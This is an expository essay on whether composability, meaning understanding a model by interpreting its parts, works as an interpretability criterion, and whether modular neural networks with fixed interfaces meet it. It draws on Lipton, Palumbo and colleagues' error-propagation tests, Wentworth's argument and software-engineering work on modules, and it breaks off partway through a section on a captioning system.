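# Composability as a criterion for interpretable models, and whether modular networks with fixed interfaces meet it

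## What Lipton wrote, and where the word "composability" comes from

Composability is one proposed criterion for interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model arrives at its outputs. A model is composable if someone can divide it into components, interpret each one, and combine the interpretations into an explanation that lets a person predict the model's output. This wording comes from Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces*, who credited it to a 2016 essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. They added their own claim that training a network to comply with a well-defined interface makes it more interpretable.

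Lipton's essay discusses "decomposability" rather than composability. Decomposability is stricter than composability in one respect and less strict in another, and Lipton attached warnings to it. The difference matters for the claim about interfaces because a network can meet one criterion and fail the other.

### Networks, modules and interfaces

Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning. A training procedure takes many pairs of inputs and correct outputs and produces a model that predicts the outputs for new inputs. A neural network is one such model, made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums them, and applies a fixed function to the result. Training compares the network's output with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A finished network can have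 millions of weights or more, with no labels showing what they represent.

A module is a part of a model that affects the other parts only through its declared inputs and outputs. *Estimate and Replace* (Hadash, Kermany and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of answering "Is 7.2 greater than 4.5?" A neural network handles the language, and an ordinary program compares the numbers. The interface between the two is the agreed form of what they exchange, which is two numbers from the network and a yes or no from the program. The message is the particular content for one input, here the pair 7.2 and 4.5.

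The network has to learn which numbers to send. Developers could write down the correct pair for each training question and train the network on those labels. In end-task training, they instead train all the learned modules only on whether the final answer is right, and the messages take whatever form helps the network answer correctly. Jacovi and colleagues count it as a merit of their method that nobody needs to label the intermediate steps. This saves work, but it also means that the training doesn't specify what the messages should mean.

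### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton first made this argument as a doctoral student, in a 2015 blog post for KDnuggets titled *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. He presented a paper on it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), the final version, appeared in the magazine *ACM Queue*, and *Communications of the ACM* carried a nearly identical text. Throughout, he challenged the common belief that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable, while deep neural networks are black boxes. He found that researchers often declared their models interpretable without defining the term, and that they wanted interpretability for very different reasons, including trust, clues about causes and the fairness of decisions. He concluded that the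 word covers several distinct ideas.

Lipton sorts these ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else a person can learn from the model, whether or not this reveals how it works. For example, a second network may generate a sentence justifying the first network's decision, a heat map may mark the pixels that most influenced an image classifier, or a diagnostic system may display similar past cases. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this post hoc way, since the processes by which people make decisions may differ from those by which they explain them. He also warns that developers could, deliberately or not, optimise an algorithm to produce plausible but misleading explanations, just as admissions officers have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when racial or gender discrimination was at work.

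Readable messages between modules are appealing because they seem to count as transparency. The pair 7.2 and 4.5 is a step in the calculation itself, and it is the only input to the comparison program.

### Three levels of transparency

Within transparency Lipton distinguishes the whole model, its parts, and the procedure that trained it.

Simulatability is his term for transparency of the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, describe a model that meets this standard, a list of seven if-then rules learned from the records of 12,586 patients that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Few models are that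 small, but Lipton points out that a large model can still take little work to follow, since a decision tree may have a huge number of nodes while any single prediction follows only one short path. He grants that "reasonable time" is subjective but says human cognition is so limited that this hardly matters. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the limit for a person of normal cognition at a decision tree two levels deep with four leaves.

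Lipton defines decomposability as transparency of a model's parts, where "each part of the model—input, parameter, and calculation—admits an intuitive explanation". For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, a reader can interpret each weight as the strength of association between one feature and the predicted label.

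He adds two caveats. The first is that the inputs must themselves be interpretable, which rules out models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features. Knowing that a weight is large is of little use if nobody can say what it multiplies. This caveat affects linear models most, because they often need elaborate preprocessing to match the accuracy of a neural network that works on nearly raw data.

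The other caveat is that a weight that looks meaningful may depend on the model's other features. In a model that predicts the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Doctors vaccinate vulnerable people more often, and vulnerable people are more likely to fall ill. Without a feature for vulnerability, vaccination serves as a proxy for it, and its weight can turn positive, as though the vaccine caused the disease. Adding the missing features can flip the sign. In the KDnuggets post, Lipton had made a similar point about a model for diagnosing diabetes. One would expect a positive weight on sugar intake, but if the data also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts the weight to it.

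In each of these cases the weight correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but the conclusion a person may draw from it depends on what else the model contains. An explanation of a single part is therefore provisional until one knows something about the other parts. This is a difficulty for any criterion that has people interpret parts in isolation.

The remaining level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. Lipton noted that there is no such guarantee for deep learning. So a description of what a module does holds for one trained network, and anyone who retrains the network has to check it again.

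### How the word changed

In the June 2016 workshop version, Lipton introduced decomposability as a "less strict" notion than simulatability. In the *Communications of the ACM* text, he presented it simply as a second notion of transparency. The change is an improvement, because neither property implies the other. A linear model with ten thousand clearly named features is decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand in reasonable time. If nobody knows what the three inputs to a formula stand for, the formula isn't decomposable, even though it is easy to work through by hand.

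Lipton called the concept "decomposability" in the workshop paper, both 2018 magazine texts and the revised preprint now online, and did not use the word "composability" in any of them.

The word "composability" doesn't come from earlier work by Jacovi's group either. Hadash and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, including Jacovi, had described essentially the same method in April 2018. They recommended it because it answered questions more accurately and needed less training data, and they made no argument about interpretability. The 2019 paper introduced both that argument and the word.

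We can only guess how "decomposability" became "composability", but a reading already in circulation may have helped. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* describes decomposability as interpretability of a model "on a modular level". This is looser than what Lipton wrote, since a module can contain a great many parameters, and it is easy to go from talking about modules to talking about composing them.

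Another related term is "compositionality", which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines as the principle that the meaning of a whole derives from the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them. A system can be compositional in this sense without anyone understanding it, whereas composability, as Jacovi and colleagues use the term, always involves a person who interprets the parts and then predicts something.

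### The definition in three clauses

In outline, Jacovi and colleagues require that a person can divide the model into components, interpret each one individually, and use those interpretations to construct "an explanation from which a human can predict the model's output".

Anyone can cut a neural network between two layers and call the halves components, though the numbers passed between them will mean nothing to a reader. Lipton's parts are the inputs, parameters and calculations that the model already has, so nobody divides the model or chooses how coarse its parts are. Under the 2019 definition, the designer chooses the size of the components, which may be as small as one weight or as large as a whole network.

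This freedom matters for interpretation. In a system where one module reads a handwritten digit from each of two images and another adds the digits, the reading module may hold a hundred thousand weights, none of which means anything alone, so the system fails Lipton's test. Jacovi and colleagues ask only for an interpretation of the module as a whole: it receives a picture of a digit and outputs the digit. Hardly any neural network could qualify otherwise. But interpreting a whole module requires a different kind of evidence. A reader can look up a weight in a linear model, whereas "this module reads digits" is a hypothesis about behaviour on inputs nobody has tried yet, and it can be false even if the module is named "digit reader".

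Decomposability has no counterpart to the last demand, prediction. Lipton asks that every part have an intuitive explanation but leaves open whether those explanations let a person predict what the whole model does. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) describes a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A person who understands both parts perfectly still cannot predict the result without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

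The demand is closer to simulatability, but it is milder, because a person may predict an output correctly without carrying out the calculation behind it. The term "simulatability" has since drifted toward this milder sense. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) test it by asking people to predict what a model will do on a given input or on an altered version of it. They compared five methods of explanation on text and tabular data. LIME, which approximates the model around a single case with a simpler one, helped people predict the model's behaviour on tabular data. On text, no method clearly helped with both kinds of prediction. Participants rated one method, which combined several types of explanation, among the best in quality, but it did not noticeably improve their predictions. People can evidently be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them predict the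 model's behaviour, which is a good reason to make prediction part of the definition.

It also makes the definition testable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that researchers can measure simulatability by checking whether people reproduce a model's output within a reasonable time and margin of error, although no standard protocol exists. Decomposability has no prescribed measure, and whether an explanation is "intuitive" is a matter of opinion.

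The definition doesn't specify what the person may look at before predicting. Someone who sees the message "7.2, 4.5" on its way to a program that checks whether the first number is greater than the second can predict "yes" without understanding the neural network. Someone who sees only the English question has to foresee that the network will pick out those two numbers and send them in that order. The two tasks hardly differ when the question is simple, but if a long document replaces the question, predicting from the message is still easy, while predicting from the document requires understanding the network. The same system can therefore look composable or opaque depending on what the person sees, and a fair test should report what that was.

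### Murdoch and colleagues on modularity

Murdoch and colleagues submitted their survey of interpretable machine learning in January 2019, within days of the Jacovi paper's appearance as a preprint. They describe a property close to composability, which they call modularity. A model is modular if a person can make sense of at least one "meaningful portion" of how it reaches its predictions without reference to the rest. This is a much weaker requirement than composability, because the rest of the model may remain opaque and nobody has to predict anything.

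Their main example clears the bar easily. It is a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, fitted to 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and it has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, the probability of death, and $g$ is a fixed function that converts it to a scale on which contributions add. The constant $\beta_0$ is the baseline. Each $f_j$ gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, which a reader can plot as a curve. Each $f_{ij}$ gives the joint contribution of two features, which a reader can plot as a heat map. When the researchers inspected these terms, they found that the model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma, although asthma raises the risk. The hospitals in the data had treated these patients aggressively, which brought their death rate below average, and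 the model had learned the result of the treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away the patients who most needed care.

The researchers could catch the error by looking at one piece because every piece adds to a single sum, in the same units, and takes named features directly from the patient's record. With enough time, a person could look up the relevant values, add them and arrive at the prediction, so the pneumonia model also comes close to full composability. The warning from the flu vaccination example still applies, because the asthma curve describes the model accurately but is badly wrong about asthma itself.

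Murdoch and colleagues are much less positive about neural networks. In their only sentence on modular network architectures, they say that these provide "limited insight into a network's inner workings". They do not give a reason, but the contrast with the pneumonia model suggests one. A component in a modular network often receives its input from another learned component, so anyone interpreting it has to trust an interpretation of whatever came before. The components may also combine in ways far more complicated than a sum. Jacovi and colleagues, writing at the same time about the same broad class of systems, were more optimistic and expected an interface by its nature to bring a gain in interpretability.

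Neither expectation settles anything without evidence. Jacovi and colleagues misquoted Lipton's essay, but the essay is more helpful here than the definition they attributed to it. Lipton insists that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition", and that anyone who claims a form of transparency for a model can show it directly. For modular networks with fixed interfaces, the definition to fix is the one with three conditions, which requires that someone can divide the model, interpret each part correctly, and predict the output from the combined explanation. A declared interface supplies the division, but the other two conditions need to be proved for each system.

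## Whether understanding each part gives understanding of the whole

Someone who has correctly described every part of a model must still be able to combine the descriptions to predict the output. In the pneumonia model, a person only has to add up the parts' contributions. In other models, the descriptions have to include more information and are harder to combine.

### What the descriptions have to satisfy

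A model can be written as a chain of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n$. The first turns the input $x_0$ into $x_1$, the second turns $x_1$ into $x_2$, and the last produces the output $x_n$. In a neural network the intermediate values are long lists of numbers, so a person needs some way of reading them. The reading of $x_i$ in human terms is written $\alpha_i(x_i)$. For example, the reading of a list of 128 numbers might be "the digit 7". An interpretation of $f_i$ is a simpler function $h_i$ that predicts the reading of the part's output from the reading of its input. To predict the model's output, a person reads the input, applies $h_1$ to that reading, applies $h_2$ to the result, and continues to the end of the chain.

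Understanding each part gives understanding of the whole only if the description of each part is correct on the inputs that part receives inside the model. For example, a module may read digits perfectly from clean scans but receive badly cropped ones from the module before it. Tests on clean scans would then show little about how it behaves in the model.

The descriptions also need a common vocabulary. If one part "detects a round stroke" and the description of the next begins "given the digit", a reader cannot connect the two, even if both are true. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, warn that if a model is divided poorly, descriptions of its parts can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative".

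Finally, a person has to be able to combine the descriptions of the parts in a reasonable time. Accurate descriptions in a common vocabulary don't guarantee this.

### An error budget

Real descriptions are only approximately right. Suppose a chain has three parts, and each part's description is right on 90% of inputs when it starts from a correct reading of that part's input. On an input where all three are right, the person's reading matches the model to the end, because $h_1$ supplies the correct reading for $h_2$, and $h_2$ supplies it for $h_3$.

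How often all three descriptions are right depends on how their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, all three are right on $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of inputs. If no two errors fall on the same input, each description is wrong on a different tenth of the inputs, and all three are right on 70%. If all the errors fall on the same difficult tenth, all three are right on 90%. When the overlap is unknown, only 70% is guaranteed.

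If the descriptions of $n$ parts are each wrong in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, they are all right in at least $1 - n\varepsilon$ of cases (or zero, if that is negative), and in $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of cases if the errors are independent. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) derives both formulas and points out that the guaranteed minimum becomes worthless once $n$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$. With 100 parts and descriptions that are each right 99% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is zero and the share under independence is about 37%.

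To be sure of following a chain of 100 parts on 95% of inputs, one needs a description of each part that is right 99.95% of the time. Assuming that errors are independent hardly lowers this requirement, which is also hard to verify. If a description makes no errors on 1,000 test inputs, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. If each of the 100 descriptions had an error rate of 0.3%, one could be sure of following the chain on only 70% of inputs.

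This arithmetic favours systems with a few large parts, but a large part usually does something more complicated, so it is harder to describe with so few errors.

### Errors that never reach the output

The budget counts an input as a failure as soon as someone mispredicts one step, which is too strict if only the final output matters. In the earlier example of comparing 7.2 with 4.5, someone who expects the message "7.3, 4.5" is wrong about the message but will still correctly predict "yes". Functions that compare, round, or check whether any of several conditions holds discard information, and this removes many errors. But if a part reports whether the number of true statements in a list is odd or even, a mistake about any one statement reverses the answer.

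Palumbo and colleagues measured how errors travel through a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", with up to five variables in total. The network has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It answered correctly on 99.76% of test formulas.

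Their interpretation has three parts. The first turns the string of symbols into a list of clauses. The second tries out assignments, and with five variables there are only 32. This second part consists mainly of 34 neurons, each of which responds when particular assignments satisfy the formula. The last part answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They tested this interpretation against four conditions they call axioms. Each condition must hold on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, which an analyst can estimate by counting failures on test data.

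Component equivalence tests each description on its own, starting from the correct reading of the part's input:

$$\alpha_i(x_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1})).$$

Prefix equivalence tests the chain. Someone who reads only the model's input and then relies entirely on the descriptions should arrive at the correct reading:

$$\alpha_i(x_i) = h_i(h_{i-1}(\cdots h_1(\alpha_0(x_0))\cdots)).$$

The analyst tests the two replaceability axioms by intervening on the network. They translate a description's prediction back into the network's internal values, substitute these for the values the network computed, run the remaining parts and check whether the answer changes. The test for component replaceability replaces one part this way, and the test for prefix replaceability replaces everything up to a given point.

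To see how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues also repeated the tests after damaging the first description so that it replaced each clause with a random clause 1% of the time. The table shows the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates of the two equivalence axioms.

| Test | Clauses | Neurons | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each description alone | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
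| Chain of descriptions | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Each alone, first one damaged | 9.4% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Chain, first one damaged | 9.6% | 21.2% | 3.2% |

The description of the neurons is wrong on 18.2% of formulas, since a mistake about any one of the 34 counts as a failure. The error budget therefore guarantees a correct prediction on only about 81% of formulas, but the chain predicts the network's answer on nearly 99%. The last part only checks whether any neuron is active, so a mistake about which one is active often doesn't change the answer.

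Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description of the neurons. It was wrong on 30.9% of formulas, more than the other description, but the chain predicted the network's answer better with it, mispredicting only 0.3%. Someone who judged the two interpretations only by the final answer would therefore choose the one that is less accurate about the network's internals.

The damage to the first description put a wrong clause into about one formula in ten but raised the failure rate for the final answer by only two percentage points. Testing the descriptions separately would not have revealed even this increase, because each later description would start from a correct reading and score exactly as before. Component tests can therefore make a chain look worse than it is, as with the neurons, or better, as here, so getting the right figure requires testing the whole chain.

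The replaceability tests showed that the easily understood label "active" leaves out how strongly a neuron responds, which is information the next part of the network uses. When reading the neurons, Palumbo and colleagues counted any activation above 0.5 as active. When they put their predictions back into the network, they had to set the active neurons to 2, because at the lower value the network changed its answer on about a quarter of the formulas.

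The results also depend on how the analyst chooses the readings. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. It had no failures when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded those values to one decimal place, the description of one step failed on every input. An elaborate enough reading can even make a wrong description pass. If a network computes $1/x$ and the description gives $x$, a reading that takes the reciprocal makes the two agree. One remedy is to allow only simple readings, such as linear ones.

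In a model with parallel branches, if two parts carry the same information, replacing one of them may leave the answer unchanged, however wrong its description is, because the other still supplies that information. Palumbo and colleagues suggest replacing several parts at once, but the general version of this test takes too much computation to run.

An interpretation that passes all four tests closely matches the network, but a person may still not be able to follow it. Palumbo and colleagues leave open whether a person can, because they consider this subjective and specific to each field.

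### Wentworth's argument that interpretability is not composable

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that "interpretability is not composable", using the ordinary computer as his example. His argument goes as follows:

1. He understands how a transistor works, at least for digital circuits. A high voltage at one terminal lets current flow between the other two, and a low voltage stops it.
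2. He understands how to wire transistors into a processor and memory.
3. He can write machine code for that processor, and a compiler for a language such as Python.
4. He can program, train and run a neural network in Python.
5. So he understands every low-level piece of a neural network and how the pieces connect.
6. He doesn't really understand what goes on inside a trained network.
7. Therefore, pieces that a person can interpret, connected in a way that the person understands, do not necessarily make an interpretable system.

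Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers can inspect every weight in a system, compute its output for any input and repeat any experiment exactly, yet still not understand it.

The fifth step is the most open to challenge. A trained network's weights are also among its pieces, and training set them, not the programmer. One could object that Wentworth doesn't understand those pieces, so the example isn't one of understood parts. He could reply that each weight is clear, since it multiplies one number by another. But knowing that a weight multiplies its input by 0.31 doesn't help explain why the network called a picture a cat. Whether someone understands a part therefore depends on the question they want to answer, and even a complete description at one level may not help answer a question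 at another.

If we accept the fifth step, the argument works, because one counterexample is enough to show that understandable parts and wiring are not sufficient. Descriptions of transistors are extremely accurate, and they share a vocabulary, because each transistor takes in and puts out voltages. The example fails the requirement that a person be able to combine the descriptions. Someone with unlimited patience could work out the network's answer transistor by transistor, but would probably come away with no better idea of how it recognises cats.

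The first four steps, however, succeed because engineers have supplied a description at each level that lets people ignore the level below. A Python programmer, for example, doesn't have to think about voltages. This approach fails at the trained network, where nobody decided in advance what the individual pieces should do.

Wentworth was mainly concerned with plans to divide a hard problem into very small pieces, such as hiring ten thousand researchers to each interpret one small circuit in a network, or breaking a task into steps small enough for a person to oversee. He objected that the more pieces there are, the more of the difficulty lies in putting them back together. A supervisor could watch a single logic gate and see nothing suspicious, even though the program it belongs to is doing serious harm.

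One commenter replied that supporters of these plans already accept his conclusion. They believe only that people can choose to build interpretable systems out of interpretable pieces, as they already do with chip factories, military operations and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, combining the pieces is more an engineering problem than a research problem, and the greater worry is that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret may be much easier to build. Another commenter doubted that people understand existing systems such as the Linux kernel well enough for the comparison to be reassuring, because our high-level accounts of them don't support firm guarantees.

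In another reply, a commenter agreed that the argument is obviously true in the extreme case, but thought that much depends on intermediate cases, where a fairly large number of components may combine safely if the interfaces between them are good and there are few strange interactions. The commenter suggested that people who want to divide tasks among many humans tend to regard language as a good interface. Wentworth called this a good description of the disagreement and said it had never occurred to him that anyone might see language that way. In his experience, people seldom fail to cooperate because they mean different things by a word like "tree". More often, someone cannot express what they want.

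The replies about engineering and interfaces seem right to me as far as they go, but they describe conditions that someone has to establish.

 

Wentworth's argument refutes the inference from "every part is understandable" to "the whole is understandable". It leaves open whether the inference holds for a particular system with few parts, tested descriptions and a simple way of combining them. Modular networks fall between his two cases. They usually have only a handful of modules. Someone designed the interfaces, as with the kernel, but nobody decided how each learned module would work, as with any trained network.

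### Whether the number of parts matters

Some formal accounts treat a model as interpretable regardless of how many parts it has. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) represents models as diagrams, with boxes for processes and wires for what passes between them. An interpretation attaches human meanings to the diagram. An abstract interpretation might label a wire "brightness", while a concrete one would also specify that 0 means dark and 1 means bright.

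Tull and colleagues stress that a diagram alone explains little. Anyone can draw one for a transformer, but the boxes inside it usually have no known meaning. Still, the wiring alone can give some knowledge of the whole. If no path leads from the input for an applicant's age to the loan decision, that input cannot affect the decision, whatever the boxes do.

Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable when every box and wire has a meaning. They apply the term even to a "huge" set of rules, although a person might need software to trace its decisions. They treat size as a matter of simplicity, not interpretability.

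By this standard, Wentworth's computer would qualify at the level of transistors, unless the user rejects "high voltage" as a meaningful term, as the definition allows. Jacovi and colleagues' definition is more demanding here because it requires that a person be able to predict the output. Software can help with that only up to a point, since in the extreme case a person could run the model itself and predict its output perfectly without understanding it.

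Gauderis and colleagues build on this work but make size part of the assessment. They measure the length of an explanation as

$$L(D) + \sum_{f} L(f) + L^{\text{int}},$$

where $L(D)$ is the length of a description of the wiring, $L(f)$ is the length of a description of what one part computes, and $L^{\text{int}}$ is the cost of relating the parts to human concepts. Splitting a part into simpler ones reduces the second term but increases the first. If the diagram grows exponentially, a person can no longer work through all the interactions.

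They also set a minimum level of detail. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is true but useless, so they require a description from which one could reconstruct what the part computes. If every reconstruction is exact, combining them recovers the whole model. In practice they allow a small error in each part, which weakens the guarantee because later parts can magnify the error. If each of ten later parts doubles its input, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1.

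Gauderis and colleagues expect the connections between parts to stay manageable. They cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be built from small functions of a few variables each, and that the number of small functions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial number can still run into the millions, so the theorem gives little assurance that a person could follow all the connections. They also use their measure instead of asking people, so it can't show how many parts a person can combine in practice.

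### Whether people can predict a model from its visible parts

If a model is usually right, a person tested on predicting its output can do well by knowing the subject, without understanding the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* guards against this by balancing the cases the model gets right and wrong. It also requires participants to predict every case, so that a method can't score well by explaining only a few easy ones.

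The task used to test understanding also matters. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants first calculated a model's output for one input, which tests whether they can carry out the calculation. They then worked out the output after a change to that input, which tests whether they can apply the calculation to a new case.

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), used linear models, whose parts are about as simple as parts can be. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some could see the weights and others saw a black box. Everyone saw the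 same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed best. Those who could see all the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

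Every part of the eight-feature model was visible and had a plain meaning, and the model's output was the sum of the parts. But seeing the parts did not help people predict that sum. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had little incentive to do the arithmetic, and an expert with a calculator would surely have done better. The researchers had not planned the comparison that singled out the eight-feature group, although both experiments gave the same result.

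Seeing the weights did not help people notice the model's mistakes either. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overestimated its price because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than those who saw a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

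## What an interface fixes: the format, the meaning and the behaviour behind it

Participants in the apartment experiments knew what every number in the model stood for, but someone looking at a modular network has to find out what the numbers or words passed between modules mean. How much a "well-defined interface" helps depends on what the interface defines.

In the earlier example of adding two handwritten digits, suppose a learned module reads the pictures and an ordinary program adds the numbers. The interface can fix the format of the message, which is a whole number from 0 to 9. It can also fix the meaning, so that the number stands for the digit in the picture. Finally, it can fix the module's behaviour by requiring it to return the right digit for every legible picture.

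A module can keep an interface's format but change what its messages mean. A module that rated the darkness of the ink from 0 to 9 would send messages in the same format as one that identified the digit. A module can also keep the meaning but behave differently, for example by reading every crossed seven as a four. That counts as a mistake only because the number is meant to name the digit.

Someone who knows only the format can predict that the sum will lie between 0 and 18. Someone who also knows the meaning can check a message against its picture, but doesn't know how often the two will agree. Only someone who knows the behaviour can look at pictures of a 3 and a 5 and confidently predict 8.

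The format is the easiest to guarantee, since a line of code can reject any message outside the permitted range. *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules* (Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera, 2021) notes that a designer can build that range into a module, but can usually only encourage the intended meaning through training. Similarly, developers can force a language model's output into a fixed template, but *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) points out that such templates typically describe the output's syntax rather than its semantics.

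Developers can declare what a message means, but the declaration is true of a trained module only if the module's messages follow the digits reasonably closely. Training on the end task doesn't ensure this.

### Where the trust in interfaces comes from

Programmers have relied on interfaces for decades. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the software engineer David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, forms every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

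The conventional design has one module each for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run them in sequence. The modules work on shared tables in memory, and the layout of those tables is the interface. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, only one module depends on how the program stores the lines, and the others call it to get a character by line, word and position. Storing the characters differently means changing every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative.

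Parnas grants that the conventional design has well-defined interfaces. But a programmer still has to know something about reading, shifting and sorting to understand its printing module, because parts of the tables make sense only in light of how those modules work. He concludes that the system "will only be comprehensible as a whole", and that the alternative, in his subjective judgment, avoids this problem. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, so the comparison is an illustration rather than a test, but it still counts against the idea that a well-defined interface is enough to make a system understandable. Parnas adds that the two designs could produce identical running programs, even though the descriptions people use to understand and change them would differ.

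The digit system does well by his standard, because nobody needs to know about pixels to understand the adding program.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gives a different reason to study parts separately. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with well-insulated rooms that are each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. For the same temperature difference, heat flows much faster between neighbouring cubicles in one room than between cubicles in different rooms. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

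Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes how brain researchers use this assumption to justify studying components in isolation and then combining the results. Simon also warned that complex systems without such a structure might be largely beyond our understanding.

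Modular networks fit this description less well than they seem to, because a short message can still have a strong effect. If the digit module sends 8 instead of 3, the sum changes by 5. The adding program is easy to study alone because the image can affect it only through a number that anyone can see.

The philosopher John Haugeland's definition of a system, from his essay *Mind embodied and embedded*, comes closer to this. The essay argues that mind, body and world are too closely intermingled to treat as separate things. Under his definition, components interact only through interfaces, which are points of contact where the interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple". Kenneth Aizawa, who quotes the definition in the blog post *Haugeland on Systems*, objects that it amounts to "unlabeled boxology". It specifies which boxes connect, but gives little information about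 what each box does.

An interface lets a person ignore the inside of a module in a neural network, but this helps them understand the network only if they have some other account of what the module does. Programmers get that account from a specification, which describes the correct output for any input.

### The missing-specification argument

According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), learned modules usually have no such specification. The paper compares them with tax software, in which one module computes a person's income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes the return. Each module's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If every module is right, the return is right too, so a programmer can trace an error in the return to a faulty module by checking the modules one at a time.

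They argue that none of this works when nobody can say what the correct output is. Developers often turn to machine learning for that reason. No rule determines the best caption for a photograph, and people disagree about which captions are good. Even where the right answer is clear, nobody expects a learned model to give it every time. Developers measure how often each model is right on sample data, and those accuracy figures don't combine into a guarantee for the whole system the way correct modules do.

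This argument treats two problems as one, but the digit example shows they are different. The first problem is that a specification is missing, as with captions. The second is that a module may not meet its specification, even when anyone can write that specification in a sentence, as with digits. The second problem is less serious, because people can label pictures and count the module's errors.

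The argument is also about whether a system works correctly, while composability is about whether a person can predict it. To predict a module's behaviour, people need to know what it does, which may differ from what it should do. A module that reliably mistakes crossed sevens for fours violates its specification but is easy to predict once someone has noticed the pattern. A tested description of the module's actual behaviour, errors included, can therefore stand in for a specification. But someone has to discover that behaviour first, whereas a module known to meet its specification already has a written description.

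Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software has these problems too. Most real specifications are informal, incomplete or unwritten, and even good ones can clash. In one of their examples, a blogging plug-in replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, while another turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works as described on its own, but if the smiley plug-in runs first, it replaces the ending that the weather plug-in looks for. This resembles John Wentworth's point that understandable pieces need not make an understandable whole, though here two pieces are enough to cause a problem.

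### A captioning system with readable messages

The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) repeats the usual hope that developers can trace a failure in a modular system to one stage and leave the other stages unchanged. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested how far this is true of a system that captions photographs.

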